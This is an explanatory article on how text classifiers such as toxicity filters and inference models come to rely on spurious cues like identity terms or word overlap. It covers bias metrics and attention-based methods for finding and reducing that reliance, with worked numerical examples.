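# Detecting spurious cues in text classifiers with attention and other interpretability methods

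## What spurious cues are and how classifiers come to depend on them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of texts that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. This procedure does not specify which words should matter, so a classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on words that merely tend to appear with a label. Researchers have developed a range of methods for detecting this.

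A hate speech detector can label the harmless sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree" hateful purely because it contains two identity terms (words that name social groups), as Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues explain in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022).

"Muslim" and "woman" are spurious cues here. A spurious cue is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label should measure. A shortcut is a decision rule the classifier has learned that relies on such a cue, for instance "comments that mention Muslims are hateful". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions.

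A classifier's reliance on a cue is how much its prediction changes when the cue changes and the rest of the text keeps its meaning. Suppose a filter gives the sentence above a hate score of 0.80. If replacing "Muslim woman" with "tall woman" lowers the score to 0.10, the filter relies heavily on the word "Muslim". If the score only falls to 0.78, the filter hardly relies on it at all. This replacement is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change that removes or swaps a suspected cue while the correct label stays the same.

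### How a transformer arrives at a score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are transformers, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. A transformer first splits the text into subword tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer, so that the vector for "woman" gradually takes in information about the words around it.

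Attention heads do the mixing. For each token *i*, a head computes a query vector *q*, and for every token *j* in the text a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share between 0 and 1 that token *j* contributes when the head builds a new representation of token *i*. For each *i*, the weights add up to 1. If the raw comparisons with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head's output is the sum of the three value vectors multiplied by those weights.

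Attention entropy, $-\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$, measures how evenly a token's attention weights are spread. If the weights are equal across four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one token has a weight of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

Classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, add a classification token, CLS, to the start of the text. A small linear layer uses this token's final-layer vector to compute the output score, usually a probability. Language models that read from left to right use the last token's vector instead, because only the last token can draw on the whole text. The operator of a filter then picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the filter flags text that scores above it. BERT's base version has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, so a single word can affect the score through many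 paths.

### How cues get into the data

The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. The classifiers trained on these comments were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Word counts in the comments explained much of this error.

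| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |

About one comment in ten was toxic (9.6% in the held-out test set). By a rough calculation, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a network that treats the word as a sign of toxicity is right more often than not on this data. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short, harmless sentence containing "gay" resembled them in both length and wording.

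The skew also appears outside Wikipedia, because people attack some groups more than others. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, gathered 1.8 million comments from online forums and had raters mark the identities referred to in a subset of them. Raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but the share was 28% for comments that referred to homosexual people, 21% for transgender people and 14% for women.

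Collection methods add to this. Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so corpus builders often search for posts with particular keywords. Those keywords then appear in the hateful class far more often than they would otherwise. Attanasio and colleagues measured this selection bias in three hate speech corpora on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.7 counts as high. All three scored above 0.85.

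Spurious cues also come from annotators' habits. The standard example is natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets. Joshi, Pan and He note in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) that workers asked for a contradiction tended to just negate the premise, and "not" became a strong predictor of the contradiction label.

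*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) sorts such processes by causal structure. In a label-generated cue, the label comes first and produces the feature, as with the crowdworkers' "not". In confounding, an outside factor influences both the label and the feature. For example, a news event might bring more mentions of Muslims and, separately, angrier comments. In selection bias, a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the label and the feature, as when hateful posts are collected by keyword search.

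### Why training picks them up, and what weakens them

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training examples, so any feature that lowers that average is useful, whatever the reason it correlates with the label. Grunenwald and colleagues measured how this affects performance by building three datasets for each of the three causal structures. In each dataset, a cue predicted the correct label during training and the wrong one in a final test. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that splits the training data into groups in which the cue's strength differs and penalises features whose relation to the label shifts between groups. On all nine datasets, the invariant method did better by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the cue reversed, but worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on validation data that resembled the training data. A developer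 who checks accuracy only on held-out data from the same source will therefore prefer the classifier that relies on the cue.

The effect of a cue is also visible inside the network. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered a set of online comments so that every comment containing "people" was toxic, and trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on it. Before training, the words whose vectors lay closest to "people" included "women", "person" and "group". Afterwards they included "idiots", "stupidity" and "dumb", which shows that the network had come to represent "people" much as it represented insults.

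That is an extreme case, because the filtered data held no harmless comment containing "people". A few counterexamples can change the outcome considerably. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied MNLI, an inference dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs. A hypothesis there that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it, so classifiers learn the shortcut "high overlap means entailment". HANS tests for this shortcut with high-overlap sentence pairs, many of which are not entailments. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists".

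A BERT network trained from scratch on MNLI scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than guessing. Models first pre-trained on large amounts of general text did better, with BERT-base scoring 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. Tu and colleagues traced the advantage to a small minority of the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs, fewer than two in a thousand, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. When they deleted non-entailment pairs in order of overlap, highest first, accuracy on HANS fell. With 6.4% removed, most of the pre-trained models were close to guessing. Deleting the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

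The counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. If developers stop training when MNLI accuracy levels off, the model will still rely partly on the shortcut.

Pre-training helped much less on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same, which contains 247 comparable counterexamples. The best model reached only 42.6% on the matching challenge set, whose sentences are longer and more complex. The problem may also be smaller than results on HANS suggest, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model got 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS right, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's own development set. Still, the shortcut has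 not gone away. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that removing the overlap lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's probability of entailment by 15 points on average, though part of such a drop can be correct behaviour, because changing the shared words often changes the right answer.

Dixon and colleagues had tried the same remedy on identity terms, adding counterexamples to the training set. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all harmless and chosen to contain the over-represented terms, which enlarged the set by under 4%. The differences in false positive rate between identity terms, summed over all terms, shrank by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages made the differences slightly larger. Overall accuracy barely changed.

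### Correlation, reliance and explanation

A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a classifier trained on it does not rely on. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, in which a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. This distinction matters because the networks that Tu and colleagues compared were all trained on the same MNLI data, yet their HANS results differed by 27 points. Counting words in the training set can identify possible spurious cues, but establishing that a classifier relies on them requires examining the classifier.

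Many of the available methods detect spurious cues by explaining the model's predictions. The explanation is usually a set of attribution scores, one per input token, expressing how much each token contributed to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it convinces people. If a filter flags "I hate all Muslims", an explanation that highlights "hate" is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if the filter had responded to "Muslims" alone.

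Human approval therefore cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights revealed nothing about the classifier's reasoning.

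They also expect no method to be faithful in every case, and ask for a graded standard of how faithful a method is for a given model and given inputs. Researchers can plant a cue, such as an actor's name, in the training data so that they know what the model learned and can grade a method against it.

### Measuring unintended bias

The harm from a classifier's dependence on identity terms can be measured without explaining its predictions. Unintended bias is a difference in a classifier's errors between texts that mention one identity term and comparable texts that do not. To test for it, Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless sentence templates ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___"), and filled each with about fifty identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same templates, any difference in error rate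 between "gay" and "straight" is caused by the term.

Error rates depend on the threshold, however, and different operators choose different ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore built their measures on the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one: 1.0 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Imagine eight comments with these toxicity scores:

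| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Without "gay" | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| With "gay" (subgroup) | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.60 |

Over all eight comments, 15 of the 16 toxic–harmless pairs are in the right order, an AUC of 0.94. That looks healthy. The three bias scores each take a different part of the table:

- Subgroup AUC uses only the comments with "gay". All four pairs are in order, so it is 1.0. A low value would mean that the classifier cannot tell toxic from harmless among comments that mention the group.
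- Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic comments without the term and harmless comments with it. The harmless comment at 0.80 outranks the toxic one at 0.70, so one pair in four is wrong and the score is 0.75. Low values point to false positives.
- Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless comments without the term and toxic comments with it. All pairs are in order, so it is 1.0. Low values point to false negatives.

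If an identity term itself raises the classifier's score, we expect a low BPSN AUC and a high BNSP AUC. Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. On the templates, "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The BPSN AUC was 0.91 in a later version, for which Jigsaw had rebalanced the training data.

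Templates cover only the identity terms chosen for them, and their sentences are much simpler than real comments, on which Borkan and colleagues found lower scores and more variation between groups. AUC also stays the same when a shift in scores is too small to change the order of any pair. Newer classifiers still show the pattern on real comments. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the forum comments and got an overall AUC of 0.940. The BPSN AUC was 0.780 and the BNSP AUC 0.948 for comments that mention white people (a group of only 276 comments), compared with 0.912 and 0.951 for comments that mention Christians. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that swapping only the identity term still reverses some of the verdicts that current large language models give on hateful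 sentences.

### The dispute over the definition

Few people would argue that the word "gay" is evidence that a text is toxic. Other words are harder to judge, and researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position, that no single word should predict the label by itself in a language understanding task. Even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out the meaning from the combination of words. With two labels, each should therefore have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. Gardner and colleagues model how real datasets depart from this. Suppose an annotator draws examples from an ideal, balanced pool, and whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, returns the example to the pool with probability *r* and draws again. The probability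 of the favoured label given the word is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is 0.5 with no bias, 0.67 when *r* is one half, and 1 when *r* is 1.

Collecting more data in the same way leaves that probability where it is and makes the departure easier to detect. Their test statistic for a word that occurs *n* times, with observed label share $\hat{p}$ and expected share $p_0$, is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

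A word that appears with one of two labels 52% of the time has a *z* of 0.4 after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000. In SNLI, MNLI's predecessor, a very large number of words fail the test, including "for", "to" and "there". Models respond to such slight correlations. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained network single words as input, the words most associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the least associated words did. As the researchers concede, one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

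The causal reply is that a word's correlation with the label is spurious when changing the word would not change the true label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing", from a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, so the strict definition counts them as equally spurious. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and the label should be expected to break among other reviewers. Eisenstein also shows that the strict condition could rarely hold. Even in a toy grammar with three-part sentences, it requires negated and plain statements to be equally common in positive and in negative reviews.

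Some shortcuts would remain even if every word occurred equally often with each label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-line training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a classifier can still memorise the pair "very good" and label "not very good" positive. Balancing pairs, triples and longer combinations of words as well would eventually leave the classifier nothing to learn.

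The causal definition seems the better guide for testing a classifier, but it requires someone to judge what affects the true label, and no statistic computed from the dataset can replace that judgement. A non-causal correlation can also be stable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and night-time light, which vary together because both depend on the moon.

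The word "not" fits neither account well. It looks like an artefact because its link with contradiction comes partly from the crowdworkers' habit, but it also changes meaning. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which no longer contradict each other if "not" is removed. They describe such cases with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without it would produce the label. Both are essentially zero for a film title such as "Titanic" in a review. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a good classifier must use it but not rely on it alone.

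The right test depends on whether the cue is relevant to the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Swapping "Titanic" for another title is a fair invariance test, but deleting "not" isn't, because the prediction should change. Detecting a classifier that relies on "not" alone requires keeping the word and changing the text around it, but the new words may cause errors for other reasons.

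Identity terms can be genuine or spurious cues. In "I hate all Muslims", replacing "Muslims" with "Mondays" removes the hate speech, so the label depends on the mention of some group. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" does not remove it, so the label should not depend on which group is named. The template test checks for this second kind of dependence by swapping one identity term for another.

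## Ranking suspect words by attention weights and attention entropy

Swapping one identity term for another shows whether a classifier relies on those terms, but someone has to suspect them first. A film-review classifier may have learned to rely on a director's name, which no standard list of cues would contain. Attention weights could help find such words. The network computes them for every text it processes, so ranking a whole vocabulary takes little more computation than running the training set through the classifier once. The ranking is useful only if attention reflects what the classifier used, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

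### From attention weights to a list of words

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, built a procedure that starts from attention and requires no initial list of suspect words. It uses the last layer of a BERT-style classifier because the output score depends on the CLS token's vector from that layer. For each text, they average the attention weight from CLS to each word across the heads.

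Attention weights are never negative, so a high weight does not show which label a word favours. The procedure takes the direction from the prediction instead. It multiplies the averaged weight by the predicted probability and adds a minus sign if the predicted label is negative. For a word *w* in a text *s*, with *N* heads, this gives

$$I(w, s) = y_s \, p_s \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{h=1}^{N} a^{(h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,w}$$

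where $y_s$ is +1 or −1 and $p_s$ is the probability. The scores are then averaged over all the word's occurrences. (The paper's pseudocode does this, while its running text divides the sum differently.)

Suppose a classifier labels "a good Spielberg film" positive with probability 0.90 and "a dull Spielberg film" negative with probability 0.80. The attention weights below are invented, and the remaining attention goes to "a" and to special tokens.

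| Word | Attention in "good" review | Signed score | Attention in "dull" review | Signed score | Average | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.270 | – | – | 0.270 | −1.31 |
| Spielberg | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.080 | 0.073 | −2.62 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.10 | −0.080 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| dull | – | – | 0.40 | −0.320 | −0.320 | undefined |

The last column is there because the printed formula takes the logarithm of the average and then lowers the result for rare words. Some penalty for rare words is necessary, since the average for a word that occurs once depends on a single sentence. But negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the formula gives no score to "dull", although its average is the furthest from zero, or to any other word with a negative average. This excludes most words that push towards the negative label. Code that dropped the undefined values would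 find cues only for the positive label. One fix is to rank the words separately for each label, flipping the signs for the negative one.

Each word's score takes its sign from the classifier's prediction for the whole review. "Spielberg" therefore gets a positive score in the first review, even though the classifier might have predicted positive only because of "good". If Spielberg's films mostly get good reviews, the name will have a positive average score even if it has no effect on the predictions, as long as CLS gives it some attention. The score therefore mixes attention with co-occurrence, which a developer could measure by counting words.

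The list from this first step contains both genuine sentiment words and spurious cues. To separate them, Wang and colleagues compare the ranking with one from a second dataset for the same task. "Good" should rank high in both film reviews and restaurant reviews, whereas "Spielberg" should rank high only in film reviews. They treat a word as suspect if it ranks much lower in the second dataset.

This comparison can wrongly flag a word such as "undercooked", which is a genuine cue in restaurant reviews but is uninformative about films. It also misses cues that are spurious in both datasets. This is a particular worry for toxicity filters because people attack the same groups on many platforms, so "gay" could rank high in every available corpus.

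In the third step, which no longer depends on attention, the researchers replace each remaining suspect word with synonyms and observe how the prediction changes. A classifier that has learned what "good" means should respond in much the same way to "great". If a director's name affects the prediction only because of the reviews it appeared in, a substitute name should not have the same effect.

### What the precision figures measure

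Human annotators checked the 50 highest-ranked words after each step. The table gives the share that they judged to be spurious.

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen (product reviews) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention alone found one spurious word in 50 on SST-2 and nine in 50 on Yelp. Comparing the datasets added one more on SST-2 and six on Yelp. The synonym step, which edits the text, brought the totals to 16 and 28 and accounted for most of the improvement on both datasets. Attention produced a useful list by itself only on the kitchen reviews, where 39 of the 50 words were spurious.

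Attention can produce a low figure in the first column even when it correctly identifies the words that matter most to the classifier. If a classifier has learned film reviews well, those should be words like "dull" and "moving", and listing them doesn't separate out the spurious cues.

The high figures are harder to interpret, because the annotators judged whether a word determines the sentiment of a text, not whether the classifier relies on it. Fifty random nouns from a cookery book would score close to 1.00 even if the classifier ignored them. The 39 kitchen words may be cues that the classifier relies on, or they may receive attention without affecting the output. Precision also does not account for cues that the method missed, and nobody knows how many cues each classifier had learned.

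An experiment on predicting people's occupations is closer to a proper test, because earlier work had already identified gendered words as cues for that task. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were among these cues. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover a real cue, though gendered words are common and a person would check them early.

Wang and colleagues also replaced attention with integrated gradients, an attribution method based on how the output responds to changes in the input, and got nearly the same precision. The later steps may therefore matter more than the score used to pick the initial candidates. Masking the words they had identified made the classifiers only slightly more robust. The gain may have been small because many of the listed words had little influence, or because the classifiers switched to other cues that remained in the text.

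Chew and colleagues removed the need for a second dataset, which is a practical obstacle. They based their score on the effect they had seen with "people", whose vector moved towards insults during training. For each word, they take its 100 nearest neighbours before and after training on the task, feed both sets to a classifier, and average the change in predicted probability. They tested the score on planted cues, with a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data. When they filtered the Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative, "movie" scored 67.4, compared with 0.09 without the filtering. "Film", which they did not filter, scored 0.03 in both cases.

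On SST-2, annotators accepted 53% of this method's top 50 words, compared with 32% for the attention-based procedure. The figures come from separate rounds of annotation, so they are only roughly comparable. The method also worked on toxicity data, where annotators accepted 43% of the top 50 words. The highest-ranked was "Canada", which few people would have suspected. Before training, its neighbours were other countries, such as Spain and Australia. Afterwards, they included "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid".

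The accepted words also show that judging words in isolation settles little, because annotators cannot see how the text uses them. On SST-2 the accepted words included "not", which reverses the meaning of whatever follows it, and "problem". In the toxicity data they included "monkeys" and "animals", both of which can be insults when applied to people.

### Attention entropy

The ranking above uses the attention that CLS gives to each word. Attanasio and colleagues used a different part of the attention matrix to calculate attention entropy, which measures how widely a word spreads its own attention. If "Muslim" takes most of its new vector from itself and little from its neighbours, its entropy is low, and the vector may be much the same in a hateful sentence as in a harmless one. A classifier can then associate the word with the hateful label whatever the context.

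A token with low attention entropy may still attend to its context. In "not good", the token "good" might give 90% of its attention to itself or 90% to "not". The entropy is the same in both cases, but in the second the network attends to the context it needs.

The method is called entropy-based attention regularisation, or EAR. For each layer *l*, it averages the attention weights over the heads to get $\bar{a}^{(l)}_{ij}$, passes them through a softmax and computes the entropy of the result for every token *i*:

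$$\tilde{a}^{(l)}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\bar{a}^{(l)}_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(\bar{a}^{(l)}_{im})}, \qquad H^{(l)}_i = -\sum_j \tilde{a}^{(l)}_{ij} \log \tilde{a}^{(l)}_{ij}$$

It then averages the entropy over the *n* tokens of the text, adds up the layers, and subtracts the total from the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha \sum_l \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H^{(l)}_i$$

Training minimises *L*, so the extra term rewards the network for spreading its attention, and the constant α sets the strength of that reward. The method's main attraction is that it needs no list of identity terms. Alternatives such as the SOC penalty, which Attanasio and colleagues used as a baseline, require someone to name the terms in advance.

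Attention entropy can also be used to rank suspect words. After training, one averages each word's entropy over its occurrences in the training data and sorts the words from lowest to highest. Attanasio and colleagues interpret the words with the lowest averages as those the classifier has overfitted to and that are most likely to cause unintended bias.

Averaging attention weights over heads can make attention look broad when each head focuses narrowly on a different token. Suppose one head gives three tokens the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Each head has an entropy of 0.11, but the averaged weights have an entropy of 0.74.

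The softmax in the formula has a larger effect. The attention weights have already been through one softmax, and their average over heads still adds up to 1, so the second softmax isn't needed to make them a probability distribution. It does flatten them considerably. The code in *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods that takes its EAR implementation from the original repository, confirms that the second softmax is part of the method. Here is what it does to two sets of weights over three tokens:

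| | Weights | Entropy | Weights after second softmax | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.54, 0.23, 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Spread | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.10 |

The gap between the two distributions shrinks from 0.69 to 0.09. Even a token that puts all its attention weight on one position gets an entropy of 0.98 on this measure, where the maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

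The compression gets worse with longer texts. For a text of 50 tokens, the second softmax confines the entropy to between 3.89 (all attention on one token) and 3.91 (perfectly even attention). For 20 tokens, the range is 2.95 to 3.00. So a token with completely concentrated attention in the longer text has a higher entropy than a token with perfectly even attention in the shorter one.

Unless the ranking corrects for length, a word that tends to occur in short texts will have a low average entropy, whatever its attention distribution. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be short, so words typical of toxic comments could rank at the top of the list of suspects for that reason alone. Comparing words only within texts of similar length, or omitting the second softmax and dividing by the maximum entropy, would reduce the problem.

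In FairLangProc, α defaults to 0.01. With twelve layers and a 50-token text, the penalty can then change the training loss by at most about 0.002, while a text whose correct label the classifier gives a probability of 0.90 adds about 0.105 to the ordinary loss. A small term can still influence training over thousands of steps, especially once the ordinary loss is close to zero, but at this setting its effect is much weaker than one might expect from the formula.

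### Does spreading attention reduce bias?

Subgroup AUC covers only texts that mention an identity group. Attanasio and colleagues reported the following subgroup AUCs, shown here as percentages, for BERT without and with EAR.

| Dataset | Without EAR | With EAR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 70.97 | 80.08 | +9.11 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.30 | 48.59 | +1.29 |
| MLMA (hate speech) | 69.38 | 74.31 | +4.93 |

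The English result is a substantial improvement, but the Italian gain of 1.29 points has little practical value. With or without EAR, the Italian classifier scored close to 50, the score expected from random guessing, so it could not tell misogynistic texts from harmless ones within these subgroups.

Subgroup AUC is also a poor measure of reliance on the identity term. If a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every text containing "woman", the order of those texts stays the same, and so does the subgroup AUC. This is why the first version of Perspective did well on this measure for "homosexual" despite its bias. The gains above show that the classifiers became better at ranking texts that mention women or other groups, but a swap test is needed to show that the term matters less.

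Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran such a test as part of a larger comparison. They trained BERT with and without EAR on forum comments that mention race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They measured reliance on identity terms by replacing them with another group's terms and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They also compared error rates between groups. All figures in the table are on a percentage scale, and lower is better.

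| Measure | Training | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when terms are swapped | ordinary | 3.17 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| | EAR | 2.95 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Disparity in false positive rates | ordinary | 0.50 | 0.03 | 5.77 |
| | EAR | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.99 |
| Disparity in false negative rates | ordinary | 10.04 | 11.98 | 30.90 |
| | EAR | 11.71 | 7.11 | 26.52 |

EAR hardly affected reliance. The change under swapping fell slightly for race, stayed level for gender and rose for religion. Disparities in false negatives shrank for gender and religion but grew for race. By contrast, counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training texts with the identity terms swapped, cut the change under swapping to 0.50 for race and gender and 0.90 for religion. However, it requires a list of identity terms, and it raised the disparity in false negatives for race to 18.45. No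 debiasing method in the comparison improved every measure.

### More spread or less

EAR is based on the assumption that wider attention is fairer. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) question this in *Should We Attend More or Less?* Widening a token's attention should help when it attends to only a few words and one of them is a stereotyped term, because it adds context, but if those words are harmless, it may bring a stereotyped term in.

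They tested the idea by changing the attention of classifiers that had already finished training. Their method multiplies the raw comparison scores by a constant β before the softmax, in every layer:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta \, q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(\beta \, q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when β is 1. The weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 when β is 0.5, and 0.98, 0.02 and nearly 0 when β is 4. Values of β below 1 therefore raise the entropy, and values above 1 lower it.

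Zayed and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity. They ran the classifier on template sentences, flipped the gender words, and compared the share of sentences it flagged before and after. Parity is 1 minus the difference between the two shares, so a classifier that flags nothing gets a perfect score. Setting β to 0, which makes every token attend equally to all others, raised fairness but damaged performance. They therefore chose the β with the best parity on validation data among those that reduced AUC by less than 3%. They did this for BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets: tweets labelled for sexism, the Wikipedia talk-page comments, and the forum comments known as Jigsaw.

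| Dataset | Network | Best β | Attention becomes | Change in parity from scaling | Change in parity from EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | wider | +1.87% | −3.30% |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | narrower | +0.94% | −0.19% |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.3 | wider | +2.72% | −1.46% |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 9 | narrower | +2.32% | +0.27% |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.4 | wider | +2.28% | −0.08% |
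| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 | wider | +0.60% | −0.41% |

Wider attention worked better in four cases and narrower attention in two. The pattern held when the researchers combined the scaling with other debiasing methods, for 36 settings in all. BERT did best with wider attention in all 18 of its settings. RoBERTa did best with narrower attention in all six settings on Wikipedia and five of six on Twitter, but in none on Jigsaw. When the researchers scaled a RoBERTa network already trained with EAR on the Wikipedia data, the best β was 10, the largest value they tried, so the scaling was undoing what EAR had done.

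EAR lowered parity in five of the six cases. Four of the six changes were smaller than their standard deviations over five training runs, so the safest conclusion is that EAR made no consistent difference, except with BERT on Twitter and Wikipedia, where it probably lowered parity. These results are compatible with the gains Attanasio and colleagues reported, because a classifier can get better at ranking texts about women while still flagging different shares of sentences about women and men.

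In the BERT rows, widening attention after training helped, but a penalty that encourages wider attention during training did not. This may be because the network can adapt during training. If EAR makes "woman" attend more widely, the network can still learn to carry the cue through the value vectors or the layers between the attention heads. It can't adapt when β changes after training, because everything else in the network stays fixed.

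The scaling results also call for caution. Demographic parity compares two averages, so a sentence that becomes flagged when the gender words flip can cancel out another that stops being flagged. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts raised parity more than scaling did for RoBERTa on Twitter (1.96%) and Jigsaw (1.24%). Scaling takes much less compute, though, because it needs no retraining.

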